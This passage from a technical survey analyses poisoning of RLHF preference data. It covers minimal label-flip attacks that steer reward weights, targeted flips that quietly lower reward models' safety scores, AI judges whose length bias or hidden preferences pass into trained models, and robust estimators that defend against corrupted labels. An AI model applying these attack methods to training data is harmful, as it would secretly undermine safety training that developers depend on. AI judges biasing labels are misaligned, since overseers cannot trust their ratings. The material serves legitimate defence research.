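The obvious attack can use more flips than necessary. Suppose all comparisons are between equally accurate responses, and the dataset has 1,000 labels with $z = (0,1)$ and 1,000 with $z = (0,3)$. Since the true length weight is $-1$, about 269 labels in the first group and 47 in the second favour the longer response. An adversary wants the fitted length weight to be 0. The obvious attack raises both counts to 500, which takes 684 flips. But a flip on $(0,3)$ moves the sum three times as far as a flip on $(0,1)$, so 530 flips in the second group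 alone are enough. These raise its count to 577 and leave the first group at 269. At a weight of 0, the model predicts 500 in each group, so the first count is 231 too low and the second is 77 too high. These errors cancel because each label in the second group has three times the weight in the sum, and $3 \times 77 = 231$.

### Lower and upper bounds

Write $\Delta = q' - q$ for the obvious attack, as a vector with one entry per comparison. Let $P\Delta$ be its orthogonal projection onto the patterns of the form $(z_1^\top u, \dots, z_N^\top u)$, where $u$ is any vector of $d$ numbers and $N$ is the number of comparisons. Another attack $\delta$ gives the same fit exactly when $P\delta = P\Delta$. For any such attack,

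$$\lVert P\Delta\rVert_2^2 = (P\Delta)^\top\delta \le \max_i|(P\Delta)_i|\,\sum_i|\delta_i|,$$

and dividing by the maximum gives a lower bound on the cost:

$$\sum_i|\delta_i| \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert P\Delta\rVert_2^2}{\max_i|(P\Delta)_i|}.$$

Kusaka and colleagues derive the same bound from the dual of the linear program, along with a matching result for other norms.

Using $P\Delta$ itself as the attack gives an upper bound. If it keeps every rate between 0 and 1, the minimum number of flips is at most $\sum_i|(P\Delta)_i|$. If it pushes some rate out of range, a blend of $P\Delta$ and $\Delta$ brings the rates back into range and needs no more flips than whichever of the two needs more. In the length example, the lower bound is 530 flips, which is the exact minimum, and the upper bound is 636.

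### Comparisons, features and cost

The adversary must satisfy $d$ equations, one per feature, and can adjust $N$ label rates, one per comparison. If the compared differences are linearly independent, so that $N \le d$, only one set of rates produces each fit, and the adversary cannot reach the same fit with fewer flips. If $N$ is much larger than $d$, an arbitrary pattern of flips lies mostly outside the $d$ directions that affect the fit, so much of it has no effect.

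A rough calculation shows when the savings should begin. Suppose an attack flips 10 percent of labels at random, and the features are random too. Projection then keeps about $d/N$ of the pattern's squared length, so $\sum_i|(P\Delta)_i|$ is about $0.8\sqrt{0.1Nd}$. This is less than the original $0.1N$ flips once $N$ exceeds about $6d$. Kusaka and colleagues found savings from about $N = 5d$ in their synthetic experiments.

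These reductions are relative to an inefficient attack. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't reduce the share of labels an adversary must flip to reach a fixed target, because the required change in the sum grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With ten times as many labels, the length example would require at least 5,300 flips instead of 530.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove that, for a given target reward, adding features never reduces the number of label flips an attack needs. Suppose the reward model in the length example gains a feature that is 1 for the longer response in pairs that differ by three units, and 0 otherwise. The model can now fit those pairs separately from the rest, so the adversary must flip labels in both groups and needs all 684 flips. The theorem applies only when both feature sets can represent the target, so it doesn't rule out that adding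 features makes new, harmful targets possible.

### Flipping whole labels

The linear program lets the adversary choose any label rate between 0 and 1. With one label per comparison, the only choice is whether to flip it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies this version for DPO with log-linear policies. Flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed multiple of $z_i$, whatever the current parameter is, so the adversary needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to a required vector. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. (Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the same fixed shift to design a version of DPO that resists such attacks.)

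This hardness gives a large dataset little protection, because the adversary can accept a fit close to the target. If the training loss has curvature at least $m$ in every direction, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the gradient at the target moves the fit by at most $\varepsilon/m$. Linear programming theory also guarantees an optimal solution in which at most $d$ label rates are partially changed. When $N$ is much larger than $d$, rounding these rates to whole labels therefore affects only a small part of the dataset.

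Geometry does set a minimum number of flips. If the required shift in $\sum_i q_i z_i$ has length $G$ and no feature difference is longer than $B$, the adversary needs at least $G/B$ flips. The paper improves this when the differences point in varied directions. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. Then $K$ flips cannot be enough if

$$G^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

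For $G = 10B$, the minimum is 100 flips if all differences are orthogonal and 10 if some are parallel. However, a single pair of nearly parallel differences brings $\mu$ close to 1. Large datasets surely contain many such pairs, so the improved bound is seldom much better than $G/B$.

A small test used 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and a target built by flipping seven of their labels. Two search methods recovered all seven flips. The resulting policy was 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean labels. Because the target was already known to be reachable with seven flips, the test shows that the searches work, but not that an adversary could reach an arbitrary target with so few flips.

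### When training also changes the features

A network that learns its own features may be able to fit the same labels with several different rewards. Kusaka and colleagues therefore relax the meaning of success, and require only that the target reward be one of the minimisers of the training loss. They show that such an attack must satisfy at least one equation,

$$\sum_i \delta_i g_i = \sum_i (q'_i - q_i)\, g_i,$$

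where $g_i$ is the gap that the target reward assigns to comparison $i$. The network can always rescale the target reward through its final weights, so at a minimum, a slight rescaling must not lower the loss. Minimising the cost under this one equation gives a lower bound, which can be far below the cost with fixed features.

They also state that the adversary can achieve this minimum if the network can learn the target reward as its only feature. This part of the result is too favourable to the adversary, because it holds the features fixed after the network learns them. In real training, the network would learn other features if they fitted the altered labels better. After the 530 flips in the length example, a network that can learn any function of length would fit both counts exactly, penalising one extra unit of length and rewarding three. The adversary would need all 684 flips to make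 this network's reward independent of length. Training the features can therefore increase the number of flips needed for steering. Kusaka and colleagues describe the low figure as possibly too conservative for judging real risks.

### Results on synthetic data and language models

In the synthetic experiments, Kusaka and colleagues drew random features and labelled the first response as preferred every time. They started from two attacks, one that flipped 10 percent of labels at random and one adapted from RLHFPoison (Wang et al., 2024). They then solved the linear program to find replacements that required less label change. The total label change always fell between the lower bound and $\sum_i|(P\Delta)_i|$, which was three to four times larger. Rounding to whole labels did little harm in large datasets. Even with one label per comparison, the average difference between predictions under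 the original and replacement attacks could be as low as about a tenth of the change that the original attack caused.

The language model experiments used RLHFPoison to make models write longer responses by flipping 5 percent of the training labels. The version that needs less compute was computed from each model's features before training, and the whole model was then trained with DPO. The table shows how much longer the responses were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

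| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in flips | Length increase, original attack | Length increase, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
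| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The reduction grows with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. A third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than features, showed no reduction.

The effect on length is less consistent. On HH-RLHF, the attack with fewer flips was weaker for all three models, and for Phi-3.5-mini it had half the effect with 30 percent fewer flips. The two sets of labels would be equivalent if the features were fixed, but training changed the features here. It is also hard to say how much the optimisation helped, because there is no run of RLHFPoison at the lower flip rate.

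The theory assumes an idealised setting in which the adversary can set label probabilities directly and knows the form of the reward model, and the victim finds the exact minimum of the expected loss. It also assumes that the adversary can flip any label in the dataset. On HH-RLHF, even the attack with the fewest flips in the table changes about 5,600 labels, and a real annotator can flip only the labels on comparisons that the developer assigns to them.

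### A few hundred targeted labels

An adversary who only wants to damage one ability does not have to reach a particular parameter. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into more interpretable features, to find 32 features related to safety. They then flipped the labels on the comparisons where these features most strongly supported the preferred response, and trained new reward models on the altered data.

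The table compares these targeted flips with random ones. The scores come from RewardBench, a test of whether reward models rate the better of two responses higher.

| Reward model | Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, targeted flips | Chat, random flips | Chat, targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 1B | 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
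| 1B | 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |
| 3B | None | 94.9 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| 3B | 0.5% | 94.7 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| 3B | 5% | 93.9 | 75.1 | 84.6 | 90.5 |

Flipping 0.5 percent of the labels, or about 500, lowered the safety score by eight or nine points and left the chat score almost unchanged. A developer who checked only general quality would have missed the drop in safety. When Shi and colleagues instead chose which labels to flip by the overall reward gap, both scores fell. With 5 percent of the labels flipped, the smaller model's chat score dropped to 57.5.

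Targeting probably matters because the chosen comparisons share a component, so their effects on $\sum_i q_i z_i$ add up, as in logit-linear selection. Shi and colleagues had a trained reward model and the full dataset, which few annotators would have. They also tested only the reward models, so the experiments don't show how much less safe a language model trained on these rewards would become.

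### Biased AI judges

Labels can also shift the fitted weight consistently in one direction without anyone choosing which ones to change. Suppose an AI judge supplies a tenth of the labels on pairs with $z = (0,1)$ and always prefers the longer response. The share of labels favoring the longer response rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the fitted length weight moves from $-1$ to $-0.65$. If the judge chose responses at random instead, the weight would move only to $-0.89$.

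Such biases are common. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges favour longer responses and responses in certain positions, and that reward models also favour longer responses. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in all but one, a Skywork model.

A judge's bias can pass through comparisons that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, the student, write number sequences. They instructed another copy, the judge, to love a particular animal. For each prompt, they measured how much this instruction raised the judge's probability of writing each of five sequences. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student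 on up to 30,000 such pairs with DPO. Logit-linear selection uses the same kind of score, but here the score sets the labels.

The judge's scores also determined which sequences to pair, so the researchers trained a second student on the same pairs with every label reversed. Any difference between the two students must come from the labels or from chance in training. The table shows the change in each student's preference for the target animal in a five-way multiple-choice question, compared with a student trained on a neutral judge's labels. The win rate is the share of 50 question wordings on which the first student preferred the animal more strongly than the second, so 50 percent means no effect.

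| Animal | Change, judge's labels | Change, reversed labels | Win rate | Win rate when the judge answers in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | $+5.5$ | $-7.9$ | 82% | 0% |
| Lion | $+9.5$ | $-3.7$ | 96% | 12% |
| Panda | $+0.3$ | $-1.1$ | 52% | 34% |

The labels clearly separated the students for cats and lions, but hardly at all for pandas. A second round of labelling and DPO reduced the separation for all three animals.

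The last column describes a more realistic judge, which reads two sequences and names the one it prefers. With this judge, the effect went in the wrong direction for every animal. When the researchers also fine-tuned the judge to like the animal, in addition to instructing it, the win rates were 2 percent for cats, 84 percent for lions and 62 percent for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues' error margins reflect only the 50 question wordings, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the students were trained again. The evidence for a hidden channel is therefore much stronger for labels constructed from the judge's internal probabilities than for preferences the judge states.

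Subtracting the neutral judge's score also makes the bias easier to transmit. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the subtraction removes everything that judges have in common, which accounted for at least 96 percent of the judges' effect in their experiments. They kept this shared part, training students to write invented syllables or numbers with a single judge's full score as the reward. In each setting, they compared 8 to 28 pairs of training runs whose judges favored different animals.

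The preference transferred in 17 of 46 valid settings at a 5 percent false-discovery rate, and one more setting narrowly missed that threshold. The effects were small. In the four significant settings where Llama students wrote syllables for fine-tuned judges, the ratio of the two animals' likelihoods differed by 4 to 18 percent across the paired runs, and the students' answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi found no transfer from judges of a different model family, whereas the selected preference data that Hu and colleagues tested did affect models from other families.

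## Recovering the parameter when some labels are false

The span condition guarantees recovery only when no labels have been falsified. In the first section's example, an adversary moved the fit to $(0,1)$ by changing only the labels on the $(1,-1)$ pairs. The altered label rates match $(0,1)$ exactly, so the developer cannot detect the tampering. To recover $\theta^*$, the developer needs extra comparisons to check the others against.

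### The redundancy condition

Pairs with parallel differences count as one direction. Suppose an adversary can set the label rates as it likes in up to $q$ directions, and the developer has unlimited labels but doesn't know which directions the adversary controls. The developer can recover $\theta^*$, whatever its value and whatever the adversary does, if and only if the differences still span the space after any $2q$ directions are removed.

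To see that this is enough, suppose $\theta$ and $\theta'$ each explain the observed rates with at most $q$ false directions. Together they have at most $2q$ false directions. In every other direction, both parameters match the observed rates, so $z_i^\top(\theta - \theta') = 0$. If the remaining differences $z_i$ span the space, then $\theta = \theta'$.

Now suppose that removing some $2q$ directions leaves differences that don't span the space. Then some nonzero $v$ is orthogonal to all the remaining differences. Suppose also that the label rates follow $\theta^* + v$ on half of the removed directions and $\theta^*$ everywhere else. An adversary could have produced these rates by falsifying the first half when the truth is $\theta^*$, or the other half when the truth is $\theta^* + v$, and no method can distinguish the two cases.

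With $q = 0$, this is the span condition. The general condition always requires at least $d + 2q$ directions. In two dimensions with $q = 1$, four non-parallel directions are enough, and the table shows why three are too few. In the table's example, the true parameter is $(2,-1)$, and the adversary has changed the label rate for $(1,-1)$ so that the gap appears to be $-1$ instead of $3$.

| Direction | Observed gap | Gap under $(2,-1)$ | Gap under $(0,1)$ | Gap under $(2,3)$ |
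|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $(1,-1)$, falsified | $-1$ | 3 | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $(1,0)$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $(0,1)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | 1 | 3 |

The developer can tell from the first three rows that some labels are false, but not which ones, because each parameter matches two of the three gaps. With the fourth row, $(2,-1)$ matches three of the four gaps, and no other parameter matches more than two.

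Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved the parallel result for industrial systems in which an attacker controls some of the sensors. One can recover the state despite $q$ hijacked sensors if and only if every change of state would alter the readings of more than $2q$ sensors. If each sensor reports once, the sensors correspond to compared directions and the readings to log-odds. Fawzi and colleagues point out that this case also matches the definition of an error-correcting code over the real numbers.

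The same proof works if the adversary controls labellers instead of directions. Whichever $2q$ labellers are removed, the differences judged by the rest must then span the space. If each labeller's differences span the space on their own, and all honest labellers share $\theta^*$, an honest majority is enough.

Redundancy helps only if the fitting method uses it. Ordinary maximum likelihood on the four directions in the table, with equal numbers of labels, gives about $(0.5, 0.3)$, which rewards length. Choosing the parameter that disagrees with the fewest directions gives $(2,-1)$. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this rule succeeds whenever any rule can, but finding that parameter is NP-hard in general.

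A faster substitute, which Candès and Tao proposed for error-correcting codes, minimises the sum of the absolute errors in the log-odds, but it needs more redundancy. For example, if the adversary instead changes the gap on $(1,1)$ from 1 to 3, then $(2,-1)$ and $(3,0)$ both have a total error of 2, although $(2,-1)$ does not match the gap on one direction and $(3,0)$ does not match it on two.

### Why the overall share of false labels misleads

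Suppose a dataset has 980 comparisons with $z = (1,1)$ and only 20 with $z = (1,-1)$, and 19 of the 20 favour the more accurate response. The fit to the original labels is about $(1.97, -0.97)$, which rewards accuracy and penalises length. An adversary who flips 18 of those 19 labels, 1.8 percent of the dataset, reverses this trade-off by moving the fit to about $(-0.97, 1.97)$. Flipping 18 labels on the $(1,1)$ pairs instead would move each weight by only about 0.05.

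Preventing recovery takes half as many flips as this steering does. Nine flips split the 20 labels evenly, but they could have produced that split from either 19 honest labels for accuracy or just one. The labels therefore can't distinguish the honest parameter from its mirror image, even though 99.1 percent of the full dataset is genuine.

Rankings of separate items have the same weakness. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) considers an adversary who can falsify the entire rate at which a pair's labels favor one item over the other. The paper proves that unlimited labels identify the scores if and only if, however the items are divided into two groups, honest pairs outnumber false ones among the compared pairs with one item in each group.

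For example, a dataset might cover two groups of 50 items, with every pair inside a group compared and each item also compared with one item from the other group. That makes 2,500 compared pairs, of which 50 link the groups. An adversary who falsifies 26 of those 50 labels can move one whole group above the other. Those 26 labels are about 1 percent of the total, and no item has more than one false comparison among its 50.

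Comparing pairs at random avoids such thin links. Agarwal and colleagues show that the scores then stay identifiable as long as fewer than about a quarter of each item's comparisons are false. The limit is about a quarter because, when the items are divided into two equal groups, about half of each item's comparisons are with the other group, and an adversary must falsify half of those to make the scores unidentifiable.

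Their practical algorithm tolerates fewer false comparisons, particularly when each item has few comparisons. It finds cycles of items around which the log-odds do not sum to zero. Each such cycle must contain a false comparison, so the algorithm removes enough comparisons to break them all.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Labels that flip at random do much less harm than labels an adversary picks. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability of a label for the first response becomes

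$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z^\top\theta^*).$$

For $\varepsilon < 1/2$ this is another strictly increasing link, so if the developer knows $\varepsilon$, the span condition is again enough to identify $\theta^*$. But false labels increase the number of labels needed to reach a given precision. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes 1.6 times as many at a gap of 0 and about four times as many at a gap of 3.

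In an intermediate case, the adversary controls a random subset of the labels and can set them however it likes. The true gap may then be known only to within a range, even with unlimited labels. For example, if the adversary controls a random 10 percent of the labels on a pair, and 73 percent of all labels favour the first response, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.46.

The next table compares the three cases for a larger dataset in which 2 percent of comparisons have $z = (1,-1)$ and the true gap is 3. In each case the adversary or chance affects 1.8 percent of all labels, and the developer makes no correction.

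| How the false labels arise | Fitted gap on $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|
| Random labels flip | 2.69 |
| Adversary rewrites a random sample of labels | 2.67 to 3.02 |
| Adversary picks which labels to flip | $-2.9$ to unlimited |

An adversary who picks the labels can spend its whole budget on the thin direction, where it controls 90 percent of the labels.

### The majority limit

No method can recover the parameter in general once half the labellers are dishonest. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) prove this in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* for voters who compare items. Suppose half of the voters answer according to scores $w$ and the other half according to scores $w'$. Either half could be the honest one, and the votes would be the same in both cases. Any algorithm whose answer is close to $w$ is therefore wrong if $w'$ is true.

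Datar and colleagues have each of several voters compare one item with many others, then discard voters whose answers deviate too far from the median. The estimated scores approach the true ones as the number of items grows, provided the share of dishonest voters stays below one half by a fixed margin. This limit is twice the one quarter that Agarwal and colleagues found for random comparisons, because the developer assigns pairs to voters and a dishonest voter can't choose to falsify one small set of links between items.

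However, the guarantee is far from practical. Datar and colleagues calculate that their theorem's discarding rule has no effect until there are more than $10^{21}$ items. In simulations with 200 items and looser thresholds, their method still did better than the standard one, whose ranking was close to random when about 30 percent of voters reversed every preference.

Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026), in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, give a lower bound that shows how the difficulty grows near one half. A user ranks $D$ objectives, such as the price and cleanliness of a hotel, and the developer sees $L$ rankings. With probability $\varepsilon$, an adversary rearranges the user's weights among the objectives before a ranking is drawn. No estimator can guarantee an average error smaller than the order of

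$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt{DL}}$$

when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/2 - 2/(D\sqrt L)$. Above that point, the error doesn't shrink at all. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ is 5, so by this formula it takes 25 times as many rankings to offset the corruption.

For a fixed $\varepsilon$ below one half, this lower bound falls to zero as rankings accumulate, but the actual error may not. With two objectives, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 73 percent of rankings put price first, the true gap between the weights is 1 if the adversary does nothing and 1.32 if it reverses the weights at every opportunity, and we can't tell these cases apart by collecting more rankings. Cao and colleagues also propose an estimator that gives every ranking its own correction to the weights and penalises these corrections so that most are zero. When rankings are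 plentiful, the upper bound on its error is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so it does not match the lower bound.

### Robust estimators and the least-covered direction

The main method for feature-based rewards discards the labels that fit worst. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker inspects the dataset and changes up to a share $\varepsilon$ of it, including features as well as labels. Their trimmed maximum likelihood estimate solves

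$$\max_\theta\;\max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)n}\;\sum_{i\in S}\log P_\theta(a_i \mid z_i),$$

where $S$ is the set of comparisons to keep. In practice the algorithm alternates between fitting $\theta$ and keeping the comparisons whose labels are most likely under the current fit. To guard against false features, it first estimates the covariance of the differences robustly and filters out suspicious ones.

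Trimming can't recover the parameter along a direction where most labels are false. In the example with 1,000 comparisons and 18 flips, only one label on the $(1,-1)$ pairs still favors accuracy. The fit to the altered data gives that label the lowest probability of any in the dataset, so the algorithm discards it first.

The theory therefore assumes uniform coverage, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $zz^\top$ is at least some $\xi > 0$. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses trimming in a setting where several agents each have their own reward. With enough data, each estimated parameter has an error of order $\varepsilon/\xi$, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of $1/\varepsilon$. The constant grows exponentially with the number of steps in a trajectory, because longer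 trajectories allow larger reward gaps.

The theorem also requires $\xi \ge 5\varepsilon$. In the example, $\xi$ is 0.04, so this condition allows at most eight false labels per thousand. As shown above, nine per thousand are enough to make the honest parameter indistinguishable from its mirror image. The two numbers are close partly by coincidence, because the threshold depends on how one scales the features.

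The condition is strict in high dimensions. If feature vectors have length at most 1, their differences have length at most 2, so the eigenvalues sum to at most 4 and the smallest is at most $4/d$. The theorem therefore holds only for a share of false labels of at most $0.8/d$. For the 4,096 features of Llama-3.1-8B, that is about one label in 5,000, even if the comparisons cover every direction equally.

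Nika and colleagues note that the nearly linear dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the best possible under uniform coverage for a single agent. The dependence on $\xi$ is also unavoidable if the goal is to recover the parameter. When a share $s$ of the comparisons covers the weakest direction, an adversary can shift the label rate there by $\varepsilon/s$. For small shifts, this changes the fitted gap by about $\varepsilon/(s\sigma')$. In the example, $\xi = 2s$, so the change is inversely proportional to $\xi$. A developer can raise $\xi$ by adding comparisons in weak directions.

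Without uniform coverage, the trimmed estimate may be far from $\theta^*$, and the guarantees are about the learned policy instead. Mandal and colleagues combine trimming with pessimism and bound how much worse this policy is than a target policy. The bound is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ or $\sqrt\varepsilon$, depending on how they measure the data's coverage of the target policy. In the multi-agent setting, the data must also cover what happens when any one agent departs from an equilibrium, and the bound is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Nika and colleagues say the known lower bounds are only linear in $\varepsilon$, so nobody knows whether $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is necessary.

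Another approach is possible when corruption is sparse, meaning that each response has only a few false comparisons. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) arranges the log-odds for every pair of $n$ responses in a table. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each entry is a difference of two scores, so the table has rank at most 2. An existing algorithm separates a low-rank table from sparse errors, wherever they occur in the table.

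The guarantee requires fewer than $n/(1024\mu^2)$ false entries for each response, where $\mu \ge 1$ measures how unevenly the table's structure is spread across responses. With 10,000 responses, this allows at most nine false comparisons per response. For a fixed $\mu$, the limit is a constant share of $n$, which is the right scaling, but that share is far below the quarter at which identification fails. Nguyen and colleagues extend the method to tables with missing entries, but typical reward-modelling data has one comparison per response, which would leave almost the whole table empty.

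### Corrupted feedback in online learning

An online learner can choose new comparisons in response to earlier labels, but so can an adversary. In the contextual dueling bandit that Di and colleagues study, the adversary sees the chosen pair and the true label in each round, then decides whether to flip it. It may flip at most $C$ labels in $T$ rounds. The learner's regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T + dC}{\kappa},$$

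apart from logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ is again the smallest slope of the link. Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for general links.

Their method is to give less weight to labels on unfamiliar differences. Each label gets the weight

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}}\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ is a weighted sum of $zz^\top$ over earlier rounds, plus a multiple of the identity. The square root measures how far one label in that direction can move the fit. After weighting, no false label contributes more than about $\alpha$ to the error, so $C$ of them contribute at most $\alpha C$. Setting $\alpha$ proportional to $\sqrt d/C$ keeps their combined effect about as large as ordinary sampling error. The price is that honest labels in new directions also count for less, so the learner takes longer to explore them.

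With 10,000 rounds, about 100 false labels do not change the order of the bound. But if a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of labels is false, the bound on average regret per round stays at about $d\varepsilon/\kappa$ no matter how long the learner runs. As in the offline case, tolerance to false labels falls as the number of features grows.

Even the algorithm Di and colleagues designed for the logistic link keeps the factor $1/\kappa$ in its term for false labels. The adversary can choose to flip labels only in lopsided comparisons, where a small change in the label rate implies a large change in the gap.

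Choosing $\alpha$ requires a guess at $C$. If the guess is too high, the regret bound grows with the guess instead of $C$, and if it is too low, the bound is no longer guaranteed. A guess near $\sqrt T$ barely worsens the bound when no labels are false. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by He and others that no algorithm can be nearly optimal without false labels and also keep average regret falling towards zero when $C$ is much larger than $\sqrt T$. An earlier algorithm, in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021), doesn't require the amount of corruption as an input. However, it applies only to a finite set of items without features, and the adversary must act before the learner picks a pair.

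*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) extends the weighting method to labels that arrive late and to features that the learner sees only after choosing, such as the delivery time of a meal. If the late features are predictable enough from the earlier ones, the regret is of order $d(\sqrt T + C + \mathcal{D})$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the average delay if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary sets them. Oh also proves a lower bound for the case without late features. It has the same $dC$ term, so delays don't change the order of the regret caused by false labels. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$ in the $\sqrt T$ term and in the term for adversarial delays.

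## Choosing both the comparisons and their labels

Recovering $\theta^*$ requires honest comparisons in at least $d$ independent directions, and more if some labels are false. But if the learner penalises large parameters, an adversary who writes and labels new comparisons can steer the fit to any chosen target with comparisons in a single direction.

### Steering with one direction

Suppose the learner minimises the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Order each pair so that the preferred response comes first. Setting the gradient to zero gives

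$$\lambda\hat\theta = \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(-z_i^\top\hat\theta)\, z_i.$$

The left side is the penalty's pull towards zero, and the right side is the pull of the comparisons. Each comparison pulls along its own $z$, with strength equal to the probability that the fitted model gives to the opposite label.

If all $n$ comparisons have the same $z$, the right side is a positive multiple of $z$, and so is the fit. To reach a target $\theta'$, the adversary therefore needs $z$ to point along $\theta'$ and to have the right length. Writing $t = z^\top\theta'$ for the gap at the target, the condition becomes

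$$n\,\frac{t}{1+e^t} = \lambda\lVert\theta'\rVert^2.$$

The fraction $t/(1+e^t)$ is the pull of one comparison along the target. It is small when $t$ is small, because $z$ is short, and when $t$ is large, because the model already predicts the label confidently. Setting its derivative to zero gives $(t-1)e^t = 1$, so $t \approx 1.2785$, and at that point the fraction equals $t-1$. Its maximum is therefore about 0.2785, so the smallest possible $n$ is $\lambda\lVert\theta'\rVert^2/0.2785$, rounded up.

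This result comes from *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015). Liu and Zhu study a teacher who knows both the target and the learning algorithm and wants the smallest training set that produces the target. They also prove that no smaller dataset produces it. Taking the inner product of the first condition with $\theta'$ gives $\lambda\lVert\theta'\rVert^2 = \sum_i t_i/(1+e^{t_i})$, and each term is at most 0.2785, whatever the differences are.

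For the target $(-1,2)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the squared length is 5 and $5/0.2785 \approx 17.95$, so 18 comparisons are enough. Solving for the gap gives $t \approx 1.2$ and $z \approx (-0.24, 0.48)$. To check, $\sigma(-1.2) \approx 0.2315$, and

$$18 \times 0.2315 \times (-0.24,\ 0.48) \approx (-1,\ 2),$$

which is $\lambda\theta'$, as required.

These labels are false. With $\theta^* = (2,-1)$ the gap is $-0.96$, so honest labellers would prefer the first response with probability 0.28, and the chance that all 18 would do so is about one in 11 billion. The labels don't match the probabilities at the target $(-1,2)$ either. Labellers there would prefer the first response 77 percent of the time, but the dataset has them prefer it every time, to offset the penalty.

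This count does not depend on the number of features. With 4,096 features, recovery would take 4,096 independent directions, while steering would still take one. One is enough because the penalty sets the fit to zero in every direction orthogonal to $z$, and the adversary chooses $z$ so that the target is also zero in those directions.

Without the penalty, steering loses most of this advantage. Liu and Zhu show that if the penalty leaves $k$ weights free, the teacher needs at least $k+1$ comparisons to produce a unique fit at a target whose penalised weights are not all zero. With no penalty, their bound is $d$, but the logistic loss requires at least $d+1$ because $d$ linearly independent differences are always separated. However, the starting point can also determine which fit is reached, as a penalty would. For example, unpenalised gradient descent from zero on 100 comparisons with $z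 = (-0.2, 0.4)$, of which 73 favour the first response, ends at about $(-1,2)$.

An adversary who cares only about which response ranks highest needs even fewer comparisons. Liu and Zhu prove that one comparison is enough to teach the direction of a parameter. Fitting to any one of the 18 comparisons alone gives about $(-0.11, 0.22)$, which ranks all responses exactly as $(-1,2)$ does.

### Outvoting honest comparisons

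Developers rarely start with an empty dataset. In their 2025 paper on policy teaching, Nika and colleagues ask how many comparisons an adversary must add, at minimum, to $\bar n$ existing ones to bring the learner's policy within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a target policy. The adversary knows the existing data, the features, the reference policy and the training method. It cannot change the existing labels, which is the only thing the adversary in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* can do.

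The existing data matter only through the gradient of their penalised loss at the target,

$$g = \lambda\theta' - \sum_{\text{existing}} \big(a_i - \sigma(z_i^\top\theta')\big)\, z_i.$$

The pulls of the added comparisons must sum to $g$. With no existing data, $g = \lambda\theta'$ and the earlier condition returns. Taking the inner product with $\theta'$ again shows that the adversary needs at least $\theta'^\top g/0.2785$ comparisons, and when this number is positive, identical comparisons pointing along $g$ achieve it after rounding up. (The paper's main theorem prints the added differences as pointing along the target, but its proof points them along $g$, as the condition requires.)

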